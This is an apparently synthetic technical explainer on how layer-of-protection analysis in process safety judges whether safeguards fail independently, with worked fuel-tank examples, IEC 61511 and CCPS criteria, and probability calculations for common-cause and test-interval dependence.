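# Independence criteria for protection layers in layer-of-protection analysis

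## How layer-of-protection analysis works and why it needs independence

Oil refineries, chemical works and fuel depots use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a particular accident will happen and to decide whether they have enough safeguards against it. An analyst takes one cause of the accident, writes down how many times a year it occurs, and multiplies that number by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop what follows. The company then compares the resulting accident frequency with the highest frequency it will tolerate. The calculation is simple, but it gives the right answer only if the safeguards fail independently of the cause and of one another, which is hard to establish.

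### Scenarios, layers and control systems

A LOPA deals with one scenario at a time. Each scenario pairs one cause with one consequence, such as the level control failing during filling and petrol spilling over the top of the tank. Scenarios usually come from an earlier study, often a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through the plant's drawings and asks what happens if pressure, flow, temperature or level strays from the design.

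The cause is called the initiating event, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines as the smallest combination of failures or errors that starts the sequence. It can be a broken instrument, a mistake such as sending fuel to the wrong tank, or something off site, such as a refinery that keeps pumping after the depot has asked it to stop. Every initiating event has a frequency, such as 0.1 per year, which means once in ten years.

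A protection layer is any equipment or human action meant to stop the scenario or limit its harm. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when needed. A layer with a PFD of 0.1 fails on average once in every ten demands. Engineers also quote the reciprocal, the risk reduction factor, which for that layer is 10. Many failures stay hidden until the layer is needed or tested. For example, a shut-off valve that has seized open looks normal until something tries to close it, so a PFD of 0.01 can mean that the valve is unable to work for three or four days in an average year without anyone knowing. A layer that passes the LOPA tests is an independent protection layer (IPL), and analysts may include only IPLs in the calculation.

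Most studies include two instrument systems. The basic process control system (BPCS) runs the plant in normal operation. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition of the international standard IEC 61511-1, defines it to include every device needed to make the process run as intended. A BPCS typically handles monitoring and alarms as well as control. The safety instrumented system (SIS) acts on the process only when it detects a dangerous condition, and then brings the plant to a safe state. It consists of sensors, a logic solver (the controller that reads the sensors and determines whether action is needed) and final elements, usually valves or pump motors. One protective action by an SIS, such as closing an inlet valve on high level, is a safety instrumented function (SIF).

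Each SIF has a safety integrity level (SIL), which is a band of required PFD:

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

### The calculation for a fuel tank

Take a tank that receives petrol from a pipeline. A level control loop in the BPCS measures the level and closes the inlet valve when the tank reaches its working limit. Suppose that this loop fails, leaving the valve open, 0.1 times a year. A high-level alarm then sounds and an operator should stop the transfer, with a PFD of 0.1. If the operator does not, an automatic trip (a SIF) shuts off the flow, with a PFD of 0.01. The general formula is

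$$f_{\text{scenario}} = f_{\text{initiating event}} \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \dots \times \text{PFD}_n$$

and for the tank it gives

$$0.1 \text{ per year} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year,}$$

or one overfill in 10,000 years.

The Kenexis training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* draws the same calculation as an event tree, a diagram that forks at each layer. If the layer works, the branch ends harmlessly. The accident occurs only on the path where every layer fails. Of the ten loop failures in a century, one gets past the operator, and one in a hundred of those gets past the trip. Because the inputs are powers of ten, an analyst can add the exponents instead of multiplying. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, remark that nobody needs software for "a 1+1+2=4 calculation", which has the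 same exponents as the tank example.

The inputs are conventional values more than measurements. The 0.1 for the control loop follows from a limit in IEC 61511. According to the UK guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, analysts may not claim fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour for a BPCS that does not conform to the standard. A year has 8,760 hours, so the floor is about 0.09 failures a year, which analysts round to 0.1. A plant may not claim a lower figure even if its own records suggest one. One reason is that small changes to a BPCS's hardware and software may not get the scrutiny that changes to a conforming SIS would.

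The operator's 0.1 is also a standard entry. It appears in a draft LOPA annex to IEC 61511, reproduced in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002). The operator's response can involve a long chain of actions. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) describes a British site where ships delivered kerosene and ethanol to the tanks. A high-level alarm sounded in the control room and on klaxons, including one at the jetty. The operator then had to contact the ship and other staff on site, who would stop the ship's pumps and then shut the valves. A single PFD covers this whole sequence, which has to be completed before the tank overflows.

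Whether 0.0001 overfills a year is good enough depends on the harm an overfill could cause. Kenexis teaches with typical targets of 0.0001 a year for a severe injury, 0.00001 for a single death and 0.000001 for several deaths. The tank meets the target if the worst outcome is a severe injury, but its overfill frequency is 10 times too high if one person could die and 100 times too high if several could. The UK fuel-storage guidance uses bands instead of single limits. For a scenario that kills between two and ten people, a frequency between 0.0001 and 0.000001 a year is tolerable only if the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A frequency below that range is broadly acceptable.

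An overfill can kill someone only if the petrol ignites with somebody nearby. Some companies multiply in probabilities for these events, called conditional modifiers, and for conditions that must hold before the cause can do harm, called enabling conditions (a tank can only overflow while it is filling). The full formula also adds up the results for every initiating event that leads to the same harm. Bridges and colleagues have watched analysts insert conditional modifiers and enabling conditions to "cook" a result that missed the target, and they advise leaving both out of LOPA.

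Engineers often run the calculation backwards to find out how reliable a SIF must be. Without the trip, the tank overfills 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year. If the target is 0.0001, the trip must reduce that frequency by a factor of 100, so it needs a PFD of 0.01, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. (The draft annex assigns a function with that PFD to SIL 1, and Kenexis assigns it to SIL 2.) If the target is 0.00001, the plant needs either a trip with a PFD of 0.001 or one more layer with a PFD of 0.1. The better trip requires more hardware, more testing and stricter engineering, while the extra layer may be just another alarm set point on an instrument the plant already owns. Both options get the same credit in the calculation, which gives everyone involved a reason to credit extra layers too readily.

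### Where independence enters

The tank calculation contains a substitution that is easy to miss. What the plant needs to know about the trip is how likely it is to fail on a day when the control loop has already failed and the operator has already failed to stop the transfer. In the notation of probability, where a vertical bar means "given that", the overfill frequency is

$$f = f_{\text{loop fails}} \times P(\text{operator fails} \mid \text{loop failed}) \times P(\text{trip fails} \mid \text{loop failed, operator failed})$$

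The formula with conditional probabilities holds whatever the layers share. LOPA replaces each conditional probability with an unconditional one. It uses the operator's failure probability over all alarms and the trip's failure probability averaged over all days, because tables and test records supply those numbers. The two formulas agree if the layers are independent, meaning here that knowing the loop and the operator have failed gives you no information about whether the trip will fail.

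Two bedside alarm clocks show why independence matters. Suppose each fails to wake its owner one morning in 100. If the failures are independent, both clocks fail on one morning in 10,000. But if both run on mains power and half of each clock's failures come from power cuts, both fail on about one morning in 200. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, the failure of two or more items from one cause. It is a type of dependent failure, in which the failure of one item changes the probability that another fails. Failures can also be dependent without an outside cause affecting both items, as when one clock falls off the shelf and pulls out the other's plug. Replacing one clock with a battery-powered one protects against power cuts, but both will still fail to wake the owner if he or she sets them for the evening instead of the morning.

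Suppose the tank's high-level alarm takes its reading from the same gauge as the control loop. If the gauge sticks at a reading that looks safe, the loop never closes the valve and the alarm never sounds. The alarm's probability of failure, given that cause, is 1, regardless of the value in the table. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* does not allow the analyst to take credit for an alarm from the tank gauge when the initiating event is a failure of that gauge.

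Human responses can depend on other failures in a subtler way, through stress. In the table of typical values that Frederickson reproduced, a trained person has a failure probability of 0.01 under no stress and 0.5 to 1.0 under stress. An operator whose control system has just failed may be closer to the higher range. The table lists 0.1 for the response to an alarm, but whether that value is fair depends on what else is going wrong at the time.

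The annex also has a worked example in which the same equipment is a layer in one scenario and the cause in the next. Pressure builds up in a polymerisation reactor and could burst the attached column. In the first scenario, the cause is a loss of cooling water, at a frequency of 0.1 a year. A BPCS loop that shuts off the steam heating counts as a layer with a PFD of 0.1. Together with an operator alarm, a relief valve and two other reductions, it brings the frequency down to once in ten million years. In the second scenario, the steam loop itself fails, also at 0.1 a year. The team does not count the loop as a layer, because it cannot protect against its own failure, and the resulting frequency is ten times higher. The team counts the layer either in full or not at all, without estimating a conditional probability.

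An enabling condition can also depend on the initiating event. Bridges and colleagues describe a water pipe in Houston that an electric heater keeps from freezing. The heater loses power once a year, and Houston has about seven freezing days a year, a fraction of 0.02. Multiplying the two gives a frozen pipe about once in fifty years, which is too low an estimate because freezing weather causes some of the power failures. Frost is therefore much more likely on a day when the heater loses power than on a day picked at random. Their rule for such a case is to drop the 0.02 factor and use the frequency of the power failure alone.

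### Origins of the method and of its strict rules

Before LOPA, there was no agreed way to decide how many safeguards a plant needed. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the textbook from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), recalls that the matter was sometimes settled by subjective arguments and emotional appeals, and occasionally by "the loudness or persistence of an individual". In the late 1980s, the US chemical industry's trade association recommended "sufficient layers of protection" in its code of practice. In 1993, a CCPS book on automation outlined a way to set the required integrity of a SIF based on the other layers present. Several companies then developed the idea separately. Some wanted to assign SILs, while others wanted a screening tool so that fewer scenarios would need a full quantitative risk assessment.

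LOPA's development also had a defensive motive. Some early standards for safety instrumented systems would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given consequence with little regard for the plant's other protections. According to Bridges and colleagues, two of whom were principal authors of the 2001 book, some of LOPA's originators needed a method to show that a plant already had adequate protection by other means. LOPA was therefore partly a way to earn credit for existing layers, so the rule for which layers deserve credit mattered from the start.

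Companies presented their methods at a CCPS conference in Atlanta in October 1997. The title of Arthur Dowell's paper placed the new tool "after HAZOP, before fault tree analysis", and participants agreed that somebody should write a book. In 1998 CCPS assembled a team from a dozen companies, including Dow, DuPont and Shell's US affiliate Equilon, and it published the textbook in 2001. US and international standards documents already suggested ways to choose a SIL, but LOPA first appeared in them in late 1999, in the draft of IEC 61511-3, the part of the standard that gives guidance on determining SILs. Its LOPA annex is informative, meaning that it illustrates the method without making it compulsory.

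The inventors of layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) expected analysts to use it for 1 to 5 per cent of the scenarios identified in a hazard study, those the study team was unsure about. But Bridges and colleagues now estimate that several million LOPAs have been performed, and some of their clients require one for every scenario.

Independence matters because LOPA is deliberately simple. Its rigid rules on what counts as an initiating event or an IPL justify the arithmetic. Bridges and colleagues argue that if analysts follow these rules, the product should be right to within an order of magnitude. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* calls independence "a key simplifying feature" of the method. When layers are independent, the analyst doesn't have to estimate any conditional probabilities, but must refuse credit to a layer that shares too much with another, even if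 it would usually help.

Some companies feed fault trees and human-reliability studies into their LOPAs. The UK guidance accepts this but warns that the assumptions behind a complex analysis become harder to keep true over the years. When the dependence between layers is too large to neglect, the usual alternative is a fault tree, as Jahanian (2025) notes in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*. A fault tree is a logic diagram that computes the probability of an event from component failures. It can show one component in several places, so a stuck gauge would appear under both the control loop and the alarm, but the calculation would count it once. Fault trees require specialist tools and skills, which is much of the reason companies wanted something simpler. For the simple method, Bridges and colleagues state that "LOPA cannot be used" if the layers are not independent.

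## The tests a layer must pass to be counted

Analysts check a layer against written criteria to decide whether it is independent enough to count. IEC gives four in the LOPA annex of IEC 61511-3, and CCPS gives seven, which it calls core attributes. Committees of practitioners wrote both lists, so they are good evidence of what the profession agrees on but weaker evidence that a layer which passes will fail independently, because a committee also has to settle on rules that plants find workable. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis, has contributed since 1994 to ISA 84, one of the committees that develop the IEC standard. He described such a compromise on the Kenexis podcast in 2025. Strict independence would allow only one function in a scenario to pass through the BPCS, but the members thought that too restrictive and settled on two.

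The second edition of the standard is in force in 2026. The complete set that IEC issued in February 2026 contains Part 1 from 2016, with a 2017 amendment, and Part 3 from 2016. IEC withdrew the 2003 edition of Part 3 in July 2016. IEC (2016) kept LOPA in an informative annex in the new edition, so the four criteria are not binding, although the clause on dependent failures in Part 1 is.

### The two lists

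The annex, in the edition that the British Standards Institution (2003) published, asks for four characteristics:

- Specificity: the layer exists solely to prevent or mitigate one hazardous event, such as a runaway reaction, though several causes may call on it.
- Independence: the layer does not depend on the other layers that guard against the same danger.
- Dependability: people can count on the layer to do its job, because its designers have dealt with both random failures (a part wears out) and systematic ones (somebody wrote the wrong specification).
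- Auditability: the design makes regular checks easy, and staff carry out proof tests and maintenance.

The annex adds two numerical thresholds. An IPL must cut the risk at least 100-fold and have an availability of at least 0.9, but a layer that is available only 90% of the time cuts the risk only 10-fold, so it meets the second threshold and fails the first. In the annex's polymerisation reactor example, only the relief valve (PFD 0.01) goes in the IPL column. The control loop and the operator alarm (PFD 0.1 each) go in other columns, but the team still includes their PFDs in the multiplication. CCPS's list has no 100-fold threshold, and analysts routinely count layers with a PFD of 0.1 as IPLs.

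The annex also defines independence more narrowly than is usual, since it mentions the other layers but not the initiating event. CCPS's definition of an IPL covers both. The worked example still follows the broader definition, because the team does not count the steam control loop as a layer in the scenario where that loop fails.

Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a consultancy's technical note, defines the CCPS attributes and links some of them to the older terms. The lists line up roughly like this:

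| IEC annex | CCPS | What the analyst has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Functionality | The layer detects this scenario and stops it in time, in every operating mode where it can occur |
| Independence | Independence | The layer still works after the initiating event and after the other counted layers have failed |
| Dependability | Integrity, reliability | The layer achieves the claimed PFD and goes on meeting its specification in service |
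| Auditability | Auditability | Somebody can test the layer and verify its design, maintenance and PFD |
| None | Access security | Nobody can alter or disable the layer by accident or without permission |
| None | Management of change | The plant reviews and approves modifications before making them |

The match in the first row is loose. Taken literally, "solely" would exclude a shutdown system that serves several hazards. Primatech reads specificity more broadly, to mean that the layer was designed as a safeguard. Functionality is the harder test to pass in practice. In its guidance in Part 2 of the standard, IEC considers a vessel whose overpressure risk must be cut by a factor of 1,000, and a proposal to combine a SIL 2 pressure trip with a SIL 1 level trip. The vessel may already have exceeded its pressure limit by the time the level sensor reacts, so the level trip could be useless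 even if it shared nothing with the pressure trip.

The annex's example seems to contain the same mistake. The team counts an alarm that sounds when the flow of cooling water is low, which makes sense if the initiating event is a loss of cooling water. In the second scenario, the steam loop fails while the cooling water flows normally, so nothing would trigger the alarm, yet the team still counts it at 0.1. (The vessel also has a pressure alarm that might warn the operator, but the team doesn't credit it.) Without credit for the low-flow alarm, the frequency before any SIF would be once in 100,000 years instead of once in a million.

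### Independent of what?

Primatech requires a layer to be independent of the initiating event, of the other counted layers and of any other element of the scenario.

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes a petrol tank with an alarm and a trip. The alarm uses the same gauge as the control loop, so it is not independent of the initiating event, in which that gauge sticks. The trip passes the independence test because it has its own level switch, set higher up the tank.

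Independence is harder to judge when the initiating cause is a human error. Chambers also considers an operator who opens the valves to the wrong tank. The illustrative figures are one error in 200 transfers and 50 transfers a year, which gives 0.25 errors a year. The gauge works in this scenario, so whether the alarm counts depends on who answers it. Primatech gives no credit if the operator who made the error also has to correct it. Bridges and colleagues go further and allow any one work group, such as an operations shift, to appear only once in a scenario. Under their rule, an alarm answered by a control-room colleague on the same shift would not count, but the automatic trip would.

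A layer cannot count if it depends on a utility whose loss is the initiating event. For example, if the initiating event is a failure of the compressed-air supply, a valve that needs that air to close does not count.

Bridges and colleagues give an example from their own experience of layers that fail the test of independence from each other. A SIF has two sensors, one logic solver and two valves, and either sensor with either valve can stop the accident. Some organisations split it on paper into two SIFs with one sensor and one valve each, then multiply the two PFDs. The result looks better than the PFD of the single function because the calculation does not account for the logic solver that both halves share, or for causes that would disable both sensors or both valves.

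The relief valve and the trip on the polymerisation reactor come closer to passing. The relief valve opens mechanically under pressure, so it needs neither the trip's electronics nor its steam valve. But polymer could plug both the relief valve and the trip's pressure connection. The annex reports that staff remove and test the valve every year and have seen no plugging in 15 years. This is only partly reassuring, because a valve with a one-in-six chance of being plugged at each test would still have about a 6 per cent chance of being clear at all 15.

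A scenario can also disable a layer that was working when the scenario began. For example, a valve may have to isolate a leak that has already caught fire. If a SIF must survive a major accident, IEC requires in Part 1 that its specification state what survival means, such as how long a valve has to keep working in a fire. To pass, the valve and its control cable must withstand the flames for longer than the valve takes to close, however good the valve's test record. Bridges and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the wall, or bund, around a tank, which can count as a layer only if the escaping liquid is below its boiling point, because the wall will not hold vapour.

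### The clause on dependent failures

Clause 9.4 of Part 1 makes an assessment of dependence compulsory. It was clause 9.5 in 2003, and IEC renumbered it with little change to the wording. It covers common-cause failures, common-mode failures (in which several items fail in the same way) and dependent failures, both between layers and between a layer and the BPCS. The assessment has to ensure that their likelihood is "sufficiently low" compared with the safety integrity that the layers must provide. It may be qualitative or quantitative, and it must consider four matters:

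- Independence between layers. IEC's guidance recommends a failure mode and effects analysis, which works through the ways each component can fail and traces the results, to find any single event that would disable two layers.
- Diversity. Buying the two pressure sensors from different manufacturers helps, but not much if both connect to the process in the same way. Marszal gives the example of two flow transmitters with separate connections to one pipe, which can plug at the same time because the same fluid runs past both.
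- Physical separation. The guidance wants the measuring points for the BPCS and the SIS as far apart as accuracy and response time allow.
- Common causes. The standard's example is plugging that affects relief valves and SIS sensors alike. Notes in the second edition add operator displays, networks and bypasses, and Marszal mentions a single switch that bypasses several devices at once.

Teams often carry out a LOPA before the SIS is designed in detail, so they cannot yet know what the layers will share. IEC therefore tells companies to reconsider common causes once the design is complete. According to Marszal, many do so in a separate exercise called IPL rationalization, in which a small group, mostly instrument and control engineers, reviews the credited layers after the LOPA. A scenario that met its target in the LOPA may no longer meet it after this review.

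IEC gives no number for "sufficiently low", and it isn't clear what the likelihood should be compared with. The petrol tank in the first worked calculation has an operator alarm with a PFD of 0.1 and a trip with a PFD of 0.01. Suppose that one shared fault, such as a technician miscalibrating both level instruments, disables the two layers together on one demand in 1,000. That is a tenth of the trip's PFD, and an assessor could reasonably call it low. But one in 1,000 is also the total rate at which the LOPA assumes both layers fail together, so the shared fault nearly doubles the overfill frequency. The combined figure is the better comparison, because the company relies on it when it declares the tank safe enough.

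The acceptable fraction is also unsettled. Bridges and colleagues put the uncertainty of a typical LOPA input at a factor of ten in either direction, so a doubling of the overfill frequency would be too small to notice. But a shared fault on one demand in 100 would raise that frequency about tenfold, and the alarm would then add almost nothing to the trip. In a qualitative assessment, assessors have to tell these cases apart without calculating either. At worst, they just tick a box. Kenexis' own software has such boxes, including one for the absence of common-cause, common-mode and dependent failures, and the quality of the answer depends on the people ticking them.

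IEC's guidance describes a SIS with redundant transmitters, logic solvers and valves that has a PFD of 0.000305, or a risk reduction factor of about 3,300. Installing two of them does not give a factor of 10 million, because both would use similar technology and follow the same functional specification, the same people might program and maintain them, and corrosion, frozen air lines or lightning could affect both. The guidance suggests pairing the first system with a simple one built from relays, which has a PFD of 0.0077 and a factor of about 130. The theoretical total is 430,000, but IEC warns that the achieved figure will be "somewhat less", without estimating how much less. It also advises that dependent failures may dominate at SIL 3 and above, and that the depth of the assessment should rise with the SIL.

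### Claims above 10,000

The second edition requires a quantitative assessment rather than a qualitative one when instrumented layers together have to supply a risk reduction of more than 10,000, whether they belong to the SIS, the BPCS or a separate hardwired shutdown. Kenexis' *when all you eggs are bpcs and sis protection layers* sets out what the company must then do. It must reconsider whether a safer process design or a non-instrumented safeguard, such as a relief valve, could supply some of the risk reduction (clause 9.2.5), and re-examine common-cause failures among the instrumented layers (9.2.6). If it still wants to make the claim, it must quantify the dependencies between the BPCS, the SIS and any other instrumented protection (9.2.7). Kenexis also words the trigger as "10,000 or more", and the difference matters because the method works in powers of ten, so a total of exactly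 10,000 is common.

One example is a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor that breaks down heavy oil with hydrogen. A runaway reaction could release a large quantity of hydrocarbons and hydrogen, and only instruments can prevent this. The BPCS can quench the reaction, and the SIS can isolate and depressurise the reactor. The initiating events occur at least once in 10 years on average. If the company tolerates one release in 100,000 years, the instruments must together reduce the frequency by a factor of at least 10,000. Kenexis handles such cases with a fault tree that traces how each component's failure affects all the systems that use it.

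This rule reflects an argument among the people who wrote the standard. By Kenexis' account, one camp wanted the standard to start from a company's chosen SIL, however the company arrived at it, while the other wanted it to constrain the risk analysis as well. The 2003 edition had been permissive about combining systems, and one of its notes gave a SIL 2 system plus a SIL 1 system as a way to meet a SIL 3 requirement. In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal treats the similar idea that three SIL 1 functions make SIL 3 as a common misconception. Their three risk reduction factors of 10 can be multiplied to give 1,000, the bottom of the SIL 3 band, only if the functions are independent of one another.

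The calculation is not compulsory for smaller claims of risk reduction, even if the layers share just as much. The combined claim for the petrol tank's alarm and trip is a factor of 1,000, so a qualitative judgement satisfies the clause.

### Where a layer begins and ends

All these tests require the analyst to know what belongs to the layer. Bridges and colleagues count anything that could stop it from working, whether or not it appears on the plant's drawings, including the small valves between a sensor and the process, isolation valves, and bypasses in hardware or software. They have found this rule the hardest for new analysts to learn. For an alarm, IEC's guidance similarly counts the sensor, the alarm display, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to end the hazard. The plant must also document the response, train the operator in it and show that there is enough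 time to carry it out.

A relief valve layer can have a much higher PFD when its boundary includes the block valves. Many relief valves have a block valve on one or both sides, and if somebody leaves one closed, the relief valve cannot protect the equipment. In studies that companies shared with the committee that wrote CCPS's 2015 guidelines on initiating events and IPLs, the relief valves had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02. The probability of a wrongly closed block valve was about 0.01 to 0.04, even though the block valves carried tags stating that they were sealed open. With 0.01 for the relief valve and 0.02 for the block valve, the layer's PFD is about 0.03, and most of that comes from the block valve, which an analyst might not have listed as part of the layer.

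The committee decided that a relief valve with ordinary tagged block valves gets a PFD of 0.1. A site can claim a lower PFD if independent audits show that staff leave block valves closed less than 0.5 per cent of the time. It can also do so by installing something more reliable than a tag, such as a pair of relief valves behind a three-way valve that always leaves one path open, or position switches that prevent start-up until the block valves are open. The relief valve in the IEC annex has a PFD of 0.01 partly because no human error could isolate it during operation.

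The originators of LOPA and the SIS standards disagree about what a SIF's PFD should include. Bridges and colleagues object that the standards calculate it from the instruments alone, which leaves out human errors, such as a technician forgetting to remove a bypass after a test or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. By their account, counting such errors can turn a SIL 3 function into a SIL 1 function. For example, a function with a hardware PFD of 0.0005 is within SIL 3, but if staff leave it bypassed for 1 per cent of the time, its PFD rises to about 0.0105, which is SIL 1.

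IEC addresses human error through requirements on design and procedure. Part 1 requires designers to allow for human capabilities and limitations, and the specification must state how staff will clear any bypass. These requirements add nothing to the PFD because, according to a note in the 2003 edition, many systematic causes of failure can be assessed only qualitatively with current knowledge.

For LOPA, the originators' argument is stronger. The formula uses the probability that the layer will not work when needed, and a bypassed trip does not work, whatever the condition of its components. The originators' evidence is limited, though, because the plant figures in their 2026 paper are for relief valves, and for SIFs they refer readers to their earlier papers. A company that includes a bypass probability without measuring it may guess too low.

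### Testing a candidate layer

Put together, the criteria give a procedure that an analyst can follow for each candidate:

1. State the scenario as one initiating event and one consequence.
2. List everything the layer needs in order to work, including process connections, isolation valves, bypasses, power, air, software and people.
3. Check that the layer would detect this scenario and could stop it, by itself and in time.
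4. Reject the layer if the initiating event disables anything on the list, or if the response depends on the person or work group whose error started the scenario.
5. Compare the list with the lists for the layers already counted. Look for shared items, and then for separate items that one cause could disable, such as similar sensors in the same fluid.
6. Check that the layer would survive the heat, pressure or vapour that the scenario has produced by the time it acts.
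7. Justify the PFD for everything on the list from test and maintenance records, and confirm that access controls and management of change cover the layer.
8. Multiply the risk reduction factors of all the instrumented layers. If the total exceeds 10,000, look for a safer design or a non-instrumented layer, and quantify the dependencies if the claim remains.
9. Repeat the comparison when the detailed design is complete.

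A layer gets no credit if it cannot stop the scenario or if the initiating event disables it. If two layers depend on each other, Primatech allows credit for only one of them. The cautious choice is to credit the layer with the higher PFD, and the alternative is to credit the one that receives the first demand. For the petrol tank, the alarm gets the credit under either rule and the trip gets none. Without the trip's factor of 100, the estimated overfill frequency rises from once in 10,000 years to once in 100 years.

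A penalty of that size gives the company a reason to remove whatever the layers share, and IEC's guidance also usually prefers a design change. If the shared part has to stay, the scenario needs a fault tree or an event tree instead of the LOPA. A fault tree can restore some of the trip's credit because it accounts for cases where only the alarm fails.

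## Probability theory on multiplying the failure probabilities of dependent layers

Giving a dependent layer no credit usually understates the protection, because such a layer still stops some accidents. An analyst who knows how often the shared failure occurs can calculate how much protection remains. The calculation also shows when multiplying the failure probabilities as if the layers were independent is accurate enough, and when it gives a result that is too low by a factor of 20 or more.

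### The missing term

Let A stand for the failure of one layer on a demand and B for the failure of another. The probability that both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B) + \text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The last term, the covariance, is the amount by which the probability of both layers failing together exceeds the product of their individual failure probabilities. It is negative if one layer is more likely to work when the other has failed. LOPA leaves this term out, which is correct only when it is zero.

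*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, gives a derivation that applies to any two components. It assigns each component a variable that equals 1 if the component fails and 0 if it works. The product of the two variables is 1 only when both components fail, so the average of that product is the probability of a joint failure. By the definition of covariance, this probability equals the product of the individual failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two variables.

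Positive dependence makes failures more likely to coincide. A trip fails if its sensor, logic solver or valve fails, and coinciding failures affect fewer demands than failures that are spread out, so an analyst who treats the parts as independent will overestimate the trip's PFD. An accident requires every layer to fail, so treating the layers as independent when their failures are positively dependent underestimates the accident's probability.

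The PFDs alone set only wide limits on the probability that both layers fail. Two layers cannot fail together more often than the better one fails, so the joint probability is at most the smaller PFD. For the petrol tank, with an alarm at 0.1 and a trip at 0.01, the product is 0.001 and the true value can be anything from 0 to 0.01. Dependence between these two layers can therefore make overfills at most ten times as frequent as the LOPA estimate. For any pair, the estimate can be too low by at most a factor equal to the weaker layer's risk reduction factor. These limits assume that each PFD is right for the scenario, which is not true of an alarm that reads the failed gauge.

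### A cause that defeats both layers

To get a number inside those limits, the analyst needs a model of the dependence. The simplest one has a single shared cause, such as a miscalibration of both instruments, which has disabled both layers with probability $s$. When that cause is absent, the layers fail independently with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = s + (1 - s)\,q_1 q_2$$

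Each $q$ value is what remains of a layer's PFD after removing the shared cause. Since $\text{PFD}_1 = s + (1-s)q_1$, $q_1 = (\text{PFD}_1 - s)/(1 - s)$. An analyst who puts the full PFDs into the formula counts the shared cause twice, though the error is small when $s$ is small. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) splits barrier failures the same way in a study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider and notes that even a small common cause can dominate the total.

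Suppose that the shared cause accounts for a fifth of each layer's PFD. Two pairs of layers then compare as follows:

| | Both PFDs are 0.1 | Both PFDs are 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause, $s$ | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Remainder, $q$ | 0.082 | 0.0080 |
| Probability that both fail | 0.027 | 0.0021 |
| Product used in LOPA | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| True value divided by product | 2.7 | 21 |

The relative error grows as the layers become more reliable, because making each layer ten times more reliable divides the product by 100 but the shared term by only ten. For a shared fraction of one fifth, the ratio in the last row is roughly 0.2 divided by the PFD, plus 0.64, so two layers with PFDs of 0.001 would have a joint failure probability about 200 times the product.

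The better pair still fails about 13 times less often than the weaker pair, but LOPA shows a 100-fold improvement. The absolute error falls from 0.017 to 0.002. However, the relative error is what matters, because the company chose the better layers to meet a target accident frequency, which may be one in 100,000 years.

The second pair looks even worse when we consider only the second layer, which fails on about 21 per cent of demands once the first has failed. Its real risk reduction factor is then about 5, but LOPA credits it with 100.

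Adding a third layer does little if the same cause defeats it too. Multiplying the PFDs of three such layers, each 0.01, gives one in a million, but the true probability that all three fail stays at 0.002. *Optimal SIL Allocation to the Safety Functions Implemented over Layers of Protection* (Alijagic, 2025) states that when layers share a component, such as a logic solver, the overall risk reduction factor cannot exceed one divided by that component's PFD. Once the total is near this limit, better sensors or more layers have almost no effect, and the plant has to make the shared component more reliable or stop sharing it to reduce the risk further.

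### Layers that age together between tests

Proof testing is one way two layers can be dependent without sharing any parts. If a device develops hidden failures at a constant rate $\lambda$ and staff test it every $T$ hours, the probability that it has already failed rises from close to zero just after a test to about $\lambda T$ just before the next one. The average over the interval, $\lambda T/2$, is the PFD used in a LOPA.

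Now suppose that staff test two identical layers on the same day. At a time $t$ after the test, each has failed with probability $\lambda t$, so both have failed with probability $\lambda^2 t^2$. The average over the interval is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda^2 t^2\,dt = \frac{\lambda^2 T^2}{3}$$

The product of the two PFDs is $(\lambda T/2)^2 = \lambda^2 T^2/4$. The true value is $\lambda^2 T^2/3$, which is 4/3 of the product. At any given moment the layers fail independently, but their failure probabilities both peak at the end of the interval. If the first layer has failed when a demand occurs, the demand has probably come late in the interval, when the second layer is more likely to have failed too.

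For $n$ identical layers the same integration gives a factor of $2^n/(n+1)$, which The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry body for functional safety, derives along with the factors for evenly staggered tests:

| Identical layers | All tested at the same time | Tests evenly staggered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 5.33 | 0.41 |

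Staggering the tests makes the covariance negative. With two layers, one is tested when the other is halfway through its test interval, so their failure probabilities never peak together. The 61508 Association derives the factors for redundant channels within one safety function, where it considers testing in rotation very unusual. The same arithmetic applies to separate layers.

Signoret (2014) gives a numerical example in *ISO/TR 12489*, a presentation of the international technical report on reliability calculations whose preparation he led. Two components each fail at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, and staff test them every 1,000 hours. Each has a PFD of about 0.05, so the product is 0.0025. The correct average probability that both have failed is 0.00313 if staff test them together and 0.00192 if they stagger the tests. (The first figure is slightly below 4/3 of the product because $\lambda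 t$ slightly overstates the probability of failure.) The probability also varies widely around these averages. Just before a joint test, the probability that both have failed is 0.009, about twice the peak of 0.0046 with staggered tests.

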